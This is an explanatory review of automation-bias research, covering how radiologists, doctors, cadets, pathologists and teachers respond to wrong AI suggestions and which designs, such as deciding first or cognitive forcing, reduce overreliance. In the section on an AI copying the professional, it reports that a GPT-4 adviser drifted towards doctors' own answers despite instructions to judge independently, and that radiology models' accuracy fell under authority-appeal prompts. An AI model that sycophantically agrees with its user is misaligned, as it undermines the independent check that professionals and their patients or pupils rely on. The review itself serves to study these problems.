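Readers did better on the AI's false alarms when they could see them, the opposite of what Dratsch and colleagues' results would suggest. They correctly cleared 21% of the healthy women whose images had set off the AI when reading alone, and 39% when reading with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade report on the full paper, describes one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers would have recalled for more tests when reading alone, but only two with three AI marks on the screen. The marks may have given readers something specific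 to examine and dismiss. Readers may also have become more reluctant to recall anyone by the second round, which would have lowered sensitivity and raised the number of healthy women cleared, whatever the AI did. The experiment can't rule this out because every reader worked alone first and with the AI second.

Experience seems to protect people better against a false alarm than against a miss. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without an AI that sometimes marked a harmless feature as a bulging artery. Inexperienced readers judged the wrongly marked scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only seven with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times both with and without it. The groups were tiny, but the result is plausible because an expert can look at a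 mark and recognise that it is wrong, whereas the missed cancers in the British experiment had no mark to look at.

### Doctors consulting a chatbot

Chatbots give broader advice than a marked image does. They offer diagnoses and reasons in fluent prose, and the doctor chooses whether to ask for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of such advice that Qazi and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT as well as the usual reference sources. For 22 doctors, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The other 22 had recommendations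 without errors.

Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3%, against 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases with flawed advice and 90.5% with sound advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so some of those offered flawed advice did not see the errors.

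These averages also cover three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap came from the other three, where the unadjusted difference would be about 23 points, compared with 11.6 across all six.

But the comparison group also had AI, so the trial shows only that doctors do worse with wrong AI advice than with right AI advice. It does not show that they do worse with wrong advice than with no AI, or that a hospital would be better off without the chatbot. Good advice may have helped the comparison group do better than its doctors could have alone, which would widen the gap even if the flawed advice did little harm.

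Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who study how doctors reach diagnoses, replied that the trial had shown the ordinary effect of wrong information. Doctors also tend to do worse after reading an error in a textbook or hearing one from a senior colleague, and nobody would call that automation bias. The term implies that people give a machine's output too much weight and miss or discount evidence against it. A doctor who is misled while making reasonable use of a usually reliable source hasn't necessarily done either.

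The patient gets the wrong diagnosis whichever explanation is right, but the objection matters because the remedy depends on the cause. If doctors are responding to wrong information as they would from any source, a hospital should spend its money on making the advice more accurate. If they are less vigilant because the advice comes from a machine, the hospital also needs to change how and when they see it.

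A trial could separate the two by having doctors work through the same cases under four conditions: no advice, correct AI advice, wrong AI advice, and the same wrong advice presented as a colleague's opinion. Comparing wrong AI advice with no advice would measure the harm, and comparing it with the colleague's wrong advice would show whether doctors trust a machine more than a person. The researchers could also make a test result that contradicts the advice available with one click and record who opened it. Such a trial would need far more than 44 doctors, or each doctor would have to work under all four conditions on different cases. Qazi and colleagues' second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, had 72 doctors but tested a way to reduce the bias.

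### Cadets, civilians and the source of the advice

A military experiment has already used part of that design. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails. The cadets had seconds to answer, then saw a recommendation and could change their answers. Some recommendations were wrong. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

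Labelling the adviser as an AI or a human made little difference. Cadets changed their answer in 6.5% of rounds after advice from an AI and 6.1% after advice from a human. The young civilians did so in 12.1% and 11.1% of rounds, and neither difference was statistically significant. This lends some support to Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although a name on a screen is a weak substitute for a trusted colleague, and the treatments produced significant differences in the full public sample of 9,000 people. Cadets switched almost twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but testing had no such effect on the young civilians.

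In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the matter, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. These percentages are out of all rounds with AI advice, including those where it was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers' statistical model gives about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians. By both measures, cadets made the error less than half as often as civilians.

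Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI explain the gap, though they can't prove it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds they were right 77% of the time, while the civilians were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so part of the civilians' higher rate may be sensible behaviour that turned out badly. The gap remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores.

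The study also reports algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' rounds and 45.1% of the civilians', and concludes that rejecting good advice was far more common than accepting bad advice. The numbers do not support a conclusion that strong. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and an AI advised in about 44% of them, or roughly 520 rounds in total. The analysis covers 516, so it almost certainly includes rounds in which the cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. Cadets in those rounds would count as averse to the algorithm even though they had nothing to change.

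### Pathologists and the pull of a number

Rosbach and colleagues separated automation bias from anchoring by using a task with a numerical answer. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with estimates from a working AI, which was accurate on about half the images. In each round, they made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown.

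The researchers measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum that one method of DNA sequencing needs in a sample. An estimate on the wrong side of the threshold could lead to an unreliable test. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, experts moved their estimate across the threshold to agree with it. This corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38. The researchers divide 38 by 560 and report an automation bias rate of about 7%, within the range of 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies.

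That figure is not directly comparable with the mammography results because its denominator includes every image, even those on which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. Dratsch and colleagues reported accuracy separately for images with right and wrong suggestions. Using all the mammograms as the denominator would make automation bias among the radiologists look much rarer.

Anchoring was more widespread than outright reversal. In a model that predicts the final estimate from the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure, the AI's figure had almost as much weight as the first estimate (0.44 against 0.55). Time pressure raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful reversals both with and without the countdown, but the estimates in those cases missed the truth by about 28 percentage points on average with the countdown and 19 without it. Experts with more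 experience relied on the AI less, and those who felt confident while using it relied on it more.

Some of this apparent influence may not be real. An expert who ignored the AI and estimated again would often land near the truth, as would the AI when it was accurate, so their estimates would be close even though the AI had no influence. Some experts would also cross the 25% line on a second look just because visual estimates vary. The study had no group that estimated twice without the AI, so it could not measure how much the estimates would have changed anyway.

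### A chatbot that left no trace in the notes

Laboratory experiments usually don't involve patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 2,069 patients, or the relatives who accompanied them, and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, two-thirds of the patients talked to a chatbot that asked about their history and wrote a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. The specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Their consultations averaged 3.14 minutes with patients who used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes with patients who didn't use it.

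To check whether doctors had copied the chatbot's conclusions, the researchers then tested whether a classification method could tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's reports from the notes of those who had not. It scored 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing between two equal groups gives about 0.5. The two sets of notes also did not differ significantly in history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

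It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't rule out automation bias. If the chatbot misled specialists in two cases out of a hundred, the notes as a whole would look the same. To find those two, researchers would have to pick out the patients for whom the chatbot was wrong and check what the specialists wrote about them. The chatbot's diagnosis agreed with the specialist's in about two-thirds of the cases the researchers compared, and most of the rest had no written diagnosis, so there were few visible disagreements to learn from. Fifteen seconds is very little time to check a report, though the specialist could check it by talking to the patient.

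### Why laboratory rates may not carry over

The tool's error rate makes the biggest difference to how many correct answers a professional loses. A doctor might, for example, give way half the time when wrong advice contradicts her right answer. In an experiment where 30 suggestions in 100 are wrong, and she would have been right alone in 24 of those cases, she loses 12 correct answers. If the same tool were wrong in only three cases out of 100 at her clinic, she would lose about one. Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, so their experiment shows how readers respond to errors but gives little information about how many errors a clinic would see.

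People may also become less watchful as tools improve. A review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation errors with a tool that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. The doctor at the clinic might therefore give way to wrong advice nine times out of ten instead of five. She would still lose only two or three answers in 100, because the tool would rarely be wrong, but almost nobody would catch its remaining mistakes.

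Test sets also contain far more disease than real life. Two-thirds of the cases in Taib and colleagues' experiment were cancers, whereas screening finds about five or six cancers in every thousand women. Readers who know they are in a study may look harder than usual, or take less care because no patient will suffer. They also work without the colleagues, earlier images and follow-up tests that catch errors in a hospital. These differences can raise or lower the laboratory rate, so no standard adjustment will convert it into a clinical one.

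*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women in which AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Some people reading the scans may still have missed cancers because the AI missed them, but the gains outweighed those losses. Sánchez classes the evidence that relying on AI can impair doctors' performance as a "signal", meaning that it rests on single studies or on designs that leave other explanations open. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, although a Greek experiment has tested teachers who check marks proposed by an AI.

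Some researchers doubt that reliance is the right thing to measure. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, point out that most experiments make a doctor accept or reject an AI's answer to a single question. At work, she might accept part of a recommendation, or follow it only because the case is urgent. A wrong diagnosis from the AI might even lead her to order a test that finds the real problem, but the experiment would record only that the AI had misled her. Sivaraman and colleagues would still measure trust and reliance, but in experiments that resemble the whole job.

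Asking people why they changed their minds helps a little. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists gave their reasons after revising a mammogram reading with an AI's help. When they changed the category, some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, and some said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A count of changed answers would not distinguish trainees who looked again from those who simply deferred to the AI. However, the pilots' false memories are a reason not to rely too heavily on people's own explanations.

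According to *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models*, a summary of their article, Rodman and Zwaan (2026) suggest another test, which is whether a person does better with an AI than alone. Rosbach and colleagues' experts did better with the AI by that test, even though harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones at the 25% line. With the AI, their average distance from the true percentage fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with the countdown.

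## Teachers checking marks proposed by an AI

Marking is a good way to test whether professionals catch a machine's errors, because few people would dispute the right mark for some exercises. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise that already had a wrong mark and asked them what mark it deserved.

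### How the experiment worked

The teachers worked in ordinary day schools and averaged about 50 years of age and 20 years in the job. Their online survey took a median of seven minutes. Each teacher marked one exercise in their own field, such as mathematics, science or ancient Greek. The exercise had five parts, and a list beside it showed whether the pupil had got each part right. The teacher only had to count the right answers and double the number to reach a mark out of ten.

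Every exercise carried the same proposed mark, 5 out of 10. About half the teachers, chosen at random, read that a colleague had given the mark, and the rest read that an algorithm had. The exercise also had, at random, either four correct parts, which deserves 8, or only one, which deserves 2. The proposed mark was therefore three points too low or three points too high.

No AI had marked the work. The researchers devised the errors with a focus group that included three educators, and checked that ChatGPT-4o made similar mistakes when they asked it to grade the exercises. Both groups saw the same work and proposed mark, and only the supposed source differed, so any difference between the groups must come from the label or from chance.

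### The grading fairness gap

Goulas and colleagues measured each teacher's error with what they call the grading fairness gap:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who leaves the AI's 5 on work that deserves 8 has a gap of 3. Raising the mark to 7 reduces the gap to 1, and raising it to 8 reduces it to 0. The gap is an absolute difference, so it also counts overcorrection. Raising the mark to 10 gives a gap of 2, the same as stopping at 6.

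| | Fair mark | Proposed mark | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "algorithm" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harsh error | 8 | 5 | 1.39 | 1.59 |
| Lenient error | 2 | 5 | 1.94 | 1.82 |

The headline result comes from the harsh error. A regression that compares teachers of the same subject in the same county, and adjusts for age, education and other characteristics, estimates the effect of the algorithm label at about 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). That is 22% of the 1.39-point gap under the colleague label. The plain averages in the table differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. Both are fair estimates of the same effect because the labels were assigned at random, but newspapers and press offices repeated the larger one, 22%.

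For the lenient error, the label made no significant difference (an adjusted effect of −0.11 points, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.41), but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for the harsh error. The evidence that the direction of the error matters comes from a further model combining both cases, in which Goulas and colleagues found a significant difference between them. This finding is less secure than the harsh result, because treating the two published estimates as independent gives a difference of about 0.41 points, give or take 0.55.

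### The pull of any proposed mark

Labelling the proposed mark as an algorithm's had a small effect compared with the error that remained when teachers thought it came from a colleague. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought a colleague had given it left an average of 1.39 points of the three-point error uncorrected, or 46%. With the algorithm label, they left 53%. When the mark was too lenient, they left 65% for a colleague and 61% for an algorithm. A school that replaced the AI with a human first marker would therefore remove only a small part of the problem.

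The teachers saw a 5 before they gave their own mark, so anchoring is the obvious explanation, but the experiment cannot show how much of the gap the 5 caused because no group marked the work without a proposed mark. Teachers' marks vary a good deal anyway. Before the main task, the same teachers each marked a sample exercise in their field, and those marks had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If marks follow a bell curve, that means they differ from the mean by about 1.8 points on average. Part of this spread comes from the different exercises used in each subject, and a checklist ought to narrow it, but some teachers would surely not have given the 8 or the 2 even without seeing the 5. Some may also have refused on principle to give a child 2 out of 10.

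The researchers cite dark clusters of marks "at the benchmark grade" as evidence of anchoring. But elsewhere in the article the benchmark is the fair mark, so a cluster there would mean that many teachers had corrected the error.

You can't tell from an average gap how many teachers accepted the 5. Suppose 46 teachers in every 100 left it alone and the other 54 changed it to 8. The average gap would be 1.38, close to the real one, but it would be almost the same if all 100 teachers had given between 6 and 7. The extra 0.30 points would mean that ten more teachers in every 100 accepted the algorithm's mark in the first case, and that every teacher marked slightly lower in the second.

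To check whether overcorrection had also distorted the comparison, the researchers dropped marks above 8 in the harsh case and below 2 in the lenient case, and the results held. They also held when the researchers kept the sign of the error, and when they moved the fair mark up or down by a point to allow for disagreement about what the work deserved.

*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) is a registered trial that aims to recruit 1,500 teachers. It could show how much a suggested mark itself affects their marking. Some teachers would mark without any suggestion, some with an AI's suggested mark, and some with the suggestion and a one-sentence reason for it. Some suggestions would be accurate and others wrong. The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, lists no results.

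### Which teachers deferred most

In the harsh case, the algorithm label widened the gap by 0.46 points among teachers under 51, by 0.44 among those with a master's degree or doctorate, by 0.49 among those who rated their technical skills highly, and by 0.53 among humanities teachers. The effect was small and not statistically significant among older teachers, those with only a first degree, those less sure of their technical skills, and teachers of science and mathematics. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference. In the lenient case, no subgroup responded to the label.

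Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing these groups because some of the confidence intervals overlap, including those for the age groups. An effect that is significant for younger teachers but not for older ones doesn't prove that the two groups differ. The humanities teachers also marked different exercises from the mathematics teachers, so the exercises may explain their result just as well as any difference between the teachers.

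Megalokonomou went further in *AI blind spot*, a news article from her university, Monash Business School, saying that the people bringing AI into schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". The subgroup figures can't support that, even if the groups really differ, because they measure how much worse teachers did with an algorithm's mark than with a colleague's. A young, confident teacher could have a large difference because she is unusually good at correcting her colleagues, and still correct the algorithm as well as an older teacher does. Finding out who misses the most AI errors would require comparing the size of the gap under the algorithm label across groups.

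### Why a strict machine might be more persuasive

After giving their marks, the teachers rated the grader's ability, intentions, fairness, responsibility and grasp of the reasons for the mark, each on a scale from −5 to +5. Goulas and colleagues then ran a mediation analysis, which tries to divide an effect among the routes that might carry it. Each route has two steps:

indirect effect = (change in a rating when the label says "algorithm") × (change in the gap for each extra point of that rating)

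In the harsh case, the researchers found an indirect effect of 0.218 points through ability and 0.143 through responsibility, or 73% and 48% of the 0.30-point total. The shares add up to more than 100% because the analysis took each rating separately, and teachers who rated a grader highly on one quality tended to do so on the others. The researchers conclude that teachers let the strict algorithm's mark stand because they saw the algorithm as competent and accountable. They suggest that harshness itself works as a sign of competence, an idea that goes back to the psychologist Teresa Amabile's 1983 study *Brilliant but cruel*.

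The ratings don't fit this account. The researchers report that teachers rated the algorithm's ability below the colleague's in both the harsh and the lenient case, although the difference was smaller in the harsh one. That makes the first step of the multiplication negative, so the product can be positive only if the second step is negative too, meaning that teachers who thought more highly of the grader left smaller gaps. The proposed explanation requires the opposite. Statistical adjustment might have flipped the sign of the first step, but Goulas and colleagues do not say that it did, and they write in one place that the AI label went with higher perceived competence and in another that it went with lower.

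The order of the questions is also a problem. Teachers gave the ratings after the mark, which sensibly kept the ratings from influencing it. But a teacher who has just let a 5 stand has a reason to describe whoever proposed it as able, so her rating may be a result of her mark. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive, but even that seems too strong.

In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou called the gap between teachers' opinions and their behaviour the most surprising finding and said that distrust "didn't make them more vigilant". That is right on average, since teachers rated the algorithm lower but still deferred to it more when it was strict. However, the most distrustful teachers may also have been the most careful, while others did the deferring. The random labels establish only that, in this sample,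 teachers who believed an algorithm had marked too harshly moved less far towards the fair mark than teachers who believed a colleague had. It is still unclear why.

### What the teachers thought an AI could not see

Nearly half of the Greek teachers (48%) reported using generative AI tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to prepare lessons, and 26% had never tried them. They were less keen to let AI mark. On the same −5 to +5 scale, their average ratings were 0.03 for whether an AI can grade fairly, −1.03 for willingness to let it grade, and −1.33 for whether doing so is ethically acceptable. Only 16% actively encouraged other teachers to use AI.

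The teachers in the sample may not be typical of Greek teachers. Goulas wrote in the Greek newspaper To Vima that about 13% of the country's teachers use AI weekly and nearly half never use it for lesson preparation. If the survey attracted teachers who were comfortable with technology, and if such teachers respond more to the label, the average effect across Greek schools could be smaller than 0.30 points.

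Some teachers added comments, and about three in four of those who expressed reservations wrote about moral or ethical blind spots, mainly that an AI can't attend to a pupil's circumstances. One asked, "Can AI perceive special circumstances, such as a student's absence due to illness?" Others mentioned learning difficulties, abused children and the children of drug addicts. One teacher wanted to know how to grade a girl from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if the school held her back.

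Teachers have information that a marking program lacks, such as the nine-year-old's two weeks of flu. But in the experiment they saw only an anonymous exercise and a checklist, so it could not show whether a teacher who knew the pupil would have resisted the 5. People also disagree about whether a mark should reflect illness or hardship at all. A teacher who thinks it should may kindly give a 4 to work worth 2, which will count as two points of error in the fairness gap.

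### Tutors and trainee teachers given wrong advice

An American experiment includes the comparison that the Greek one lacked. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited online to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise mostly means praising effort and specific work instead of saying "good job". Everyone first took a short course on effective praise. Each person then judged five sets of 20 remarks, one alone and four with an AI's verdict in various formats. The AI was wrong about four remarks in each set.

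On those four cases, the tutors gave the wrong answer 52% of the time without AI and 66% of the time when they saw its verdict. The other participants went from 54% to 76%. The cases were hard even without AI, so its advice accounts for only about 14 points of the tutors' 66%. When the AI added written reasons for its verdict, the error rates rose to 75% for the tutors and 80% for the others.

Tutors also resisted the AI when it was right. A rough estimate from the averages is that, in a set of 20 remarks, the tutors lost about 0.6 correct answers by seeing the AI's verdict on the four it had misjudged and gained about 0.7 on the other 16. They ended up almost where they had started, at 70%. The online recruits lost about 0.9 and gained about 1.4, which raised their accuracy from 71% to 74%. The AI alone was right on 80%.

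Chen and colleagues call this a paradox of expertise, in which experienced tutors overrule good advice. But their tutors were 22 on average and, working alone, did no better than the online recruits. The result fits young people who have some training but are more confident than skilled at this task. We can't infer from it how a teacher with 20 years' experience would behave.

Wrong advice also misleads trainee teachers on questions closer to daily classroom life. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026), students at a Chinese university read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it, each from four options. In one, a pupil rarely spoke in front of the class but took notes, finished tasks and took part in other ways. The misleading advice was to treat the silence as low engagement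 and call on pupils at random. A panel of seven experts had judged that silence alone was too little evidence.

Half of the AI's advice was sound and half was misleading. Of the 240 trainees, 80 made their own decision before seeing the advice, 80 saw the advice first, and 80 had no AI. When the advice was misleading, the trainees who decided first had 1.9 times the odds of matching the experts on both plan and reason. For example, if the advice-first group matched the experts half the time, the other group would do so about two-thirds of the time. The trainees who decided first were also much less likely to copy the misleading advice in full. They did slightly worse when the advice was sound. That difference was not significant, but Yan's study had too few participants to rule out a real disadvantage.

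A researcher made the misleading texts by revising a model's drafts until each contained one plausible error. Trainees may find an ordinary chatbot's errors harder to spot, because no expert panel has checked them.

Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, found no such benefit from deciding first. Fifty-nine trainee teachers predicted the final grades of 25 pupils from facts such as earlier grades and absences, and saw a program's prediction either before or after making their own. The two groups' errors did not differ significantly in size. The program was a real one, not designed to mislead, so there were fewer bad suggestions for deciding first to protect against.

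After each prediction, trainees rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 7. The ratings averaged about 6 when the AI had agreed with them and a little over 4 when it had not. Nobody told them the pupil's actual grade, so they were trusting the AI for agreeing with them without knowing who was right.

### Advice that fits what people already think

In *'Just like I thought'*, an experiment with a mock crime-prediction system, Dutch police officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not affect their trust. *Confirmation bias and trust*, a study of science teachers who had tried several AI tools, reports that the teachers were reluctant to accept recommendations that contradicted what they already knew.

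This looks like the opposite of what happened in Greece, where teachers left much of the AI's marking error uncorrected even though the checklist contradicted the mark. One possible reason is that the Greek teachers had no particular pupil in mind. Police officers and science teachers already had opinions before they saw the AI's advice, which gave them grounds to reject it. Yan's trainees, who did better after committing to an answer, fit this explanation. But nobody has varied how much teachers know about a pupil while holding the AI's error constant, which a proper test would require.

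Agreement with prior beliefs can also do harm, as Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc showed in a set of Dutch experiments on how people use algorithms in public decisions. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that other evidence contradicted. The researchers found no evidence that people gave extra weight to the algorithm. This matches the Greek result for lenient marks and the behaviour of the West Point cadets, who treated advice from an AI and from a human analyst much alike, but it conflicts with the Greek result for harsh marks.

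In the second experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, a pattern the researchers call selective adherence. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. The pattern did not appear in a third experiment, with civil servants. The researchers suggest that officials had become more wary after the recent childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, in which an algorithm had contributed to discrimination.

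Selective adherence would matter a great deal in marking. Teachers might let a harsh 5 stand more readily for a pupil they already expected little from. The Greek teachers saw exercises without names, and their average gap would not reveal such a pattern. Another registered experiment, *Teacher Biases and AI*, is designed to look for it. Teachers mark a real pupil's script under different names, with or without access to an AI, and the researchers can then see whether the AI reduces or increases the effect of the name on the mark.

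## How the order and form of AI advice change what professionals do

The Greek teachers who checked a wrong mark all saw the proposed 5 out of 10 before giving their own. A designer could have asked for their mark first, attached a warning to the 5, given reasons for it, or listed the pupil's mistakes instead. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, divides remedies for overreliance into those that push people to weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them judge how far to trust the system, for example by showing its reasons or its confidence. Researchers have tested both kinds mostly on doctors and on volunteers recruited online.

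### Whose opinion comes first

A person who sees the AI's answer first may anchor on it, with no view of her own to compare it with. In Yan's experiment, trainee teachers resisted misleading advice better when they had decided first, but half of the advice was misleading. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order with an AI that was usually right.

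In one study, 70 American doctors, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. A version of GPT-4 with special instructions analysed the case independently, then listed in a table where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed, and briefly critiqued each diagnosis. One group of 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other 43 answered using their usual reference sources, pasted the case and their answers into the chat, and could then revise their answers.

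Doctors scored 75% on average with the usual sources alone, 82% when the AI gave a second opinion and 85% when it gave the first opinion. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group that used it. The three-point gap between the two orders was not significant either (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient most, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than the others (interval 1.1 to 16).

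The 75% comes from the first answers of the doctors who later saw the AI. They attempted every case twice, so some of their seven-point gain may come from looking again. On the second attempt, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Everett's and Yan's results are compatible if the value of deciding first depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose that deciding first saves 15 correct answers in every 100 cases with wrong advice and loses three in every 100 with right advice. These effects cancel out when one piece of advice in six is wrong (15 × 1/6 = 3 × 5/6 = 2.5). With a more accurate tool, people get more right answers by seeing the advice first. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) cites research consistent with this, in which diagnostic suggestions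 helped doctors before they had formed a hypothesis but hardly at all afterwards.

If the school's tool gives bad advice about one child in twenty, asking the teacher to record a plan for the nine-year-old before she sees the tool's recommendation might slightly lower the number of correct reading referrals. But the school would know that she had a plan, and she could give the boy's parents reasons of her own. Some schools would accept a small loss of accuracy for that, though a parent whose child missed a referral as a result might reasonably object.

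### When the AI copies the professional

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI anchored on doctors' answers. They compared 29 cases in which the doctor answered first with 29 in which the AI did. The AI's list of five diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the doctor-first cases and 3% of the AI-first cases. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52% and 24% of cases respectively. The AI had instructions to make an independent assessment, but it sometimes drifted towards the doctor's answers. The researchers link this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy.

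A second opinion is less useful if it partly copies the first. If a teacher and a model each judge 80% of referrals correctly and make their mistakes independently, they are right 94% of the time when they agree (0.64 ÷ 0.68). If the model simply repeats what the teacher has told it in half of all cases, this falls to 86% (0.72 ÷ 0.84), only slightly better than the teacher alone. She has no way to tell the difference, because the screen looks the same in both situations.

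A model's answer can also shift toward the opinion of someone the user mentions. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* reports that models correctly answered an average of 84.8% of text-only radiology questions with neutral prompts, 80.4% with a prompt designed to anchor them, and 63.7% with one that appealed to authority. A teacher who types "the educational psychologist thinks he's fine" about a pupil may therefore learn little from the model's agreement.

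Software could avoid the problem by sending the model the case without the professional's answer and showing both opinions only when both exist. With an ordinary chatbot, the teacher can get an independent opinion by opening a new conversation and leaving out her plan to wait until Easter. She still has to describe the plan if she wants the model to find its weak points, so she needs a separate conversation for that.

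### Making people think first

Doctors used cognitive forcing techniques long before chatbots existed. These techniques, such as checklists and the "diagnostic time-out" (a deliberate pause to reconsider a case), make people think before they accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. It argued that people over-rely on AI because they rarely examine each recommendation and instead form a general impression of whether the AI is any good, which the mere presence of an explanation can improve.

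The researchers showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion and reasons at once, and some of these also saw a note when the AI was uncertain. Others faced one of three kinds of forcing: they had to click to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the screen claimed the AI was processing the image. The table gives the share of answers that picked the right ingredient to remove.

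| | No AI | Advice and reasons shown at once | Advice with forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Its 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong should have added nearly five points overall, but accuracy across all meals barely changed, probably because people who stopped to think also rejected some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing were right on about 67% of meals, compared with about 72% for people without it.

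Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Participants who trusted the AI more and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. On average, participants found the forcing designs more complex than simple explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but their ratings for trust and liking differed little between the two, and neither difference was significant. The dislike was fairly mild, at least over 13 meals, but a doctor who faces a 30-second delay forty times a day might dislike it more.

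The researchers also used a short questionnaire on "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys mental effort, to see who benefited from forcing. On the harder test of choosing both the ingredient and its best replacement when the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effort rose from 2% correct to 11% with forcing. Others rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. On the ingredient alone, people who enjoy effort rose from 8% to 29% and others from 9% to 26%, so forcing helped both groups.

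Cognitive forcing fails in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forms of forcing did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations, especially among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that forcing gives people time to think but no new information. More time can help someone spot the rice on a plate, but it can't show them from a file whether a patient will commit an assault.

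Recent work has moved from asking whether friction helps to asking how much of it people will tolerate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can overload people, lower their performance and reduce their trust in the system. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) recommends that scientists pause deliberately, but only before an AI-assisted contribution feeds into a consequential research decision. No experiment has tested this proposal yet, but the restriction makes sense because three minutes of writing before each of twenty referrals would take a teacher an hour. The school could ask for that writing before referrals and let her accept a suggested reading book with one click.

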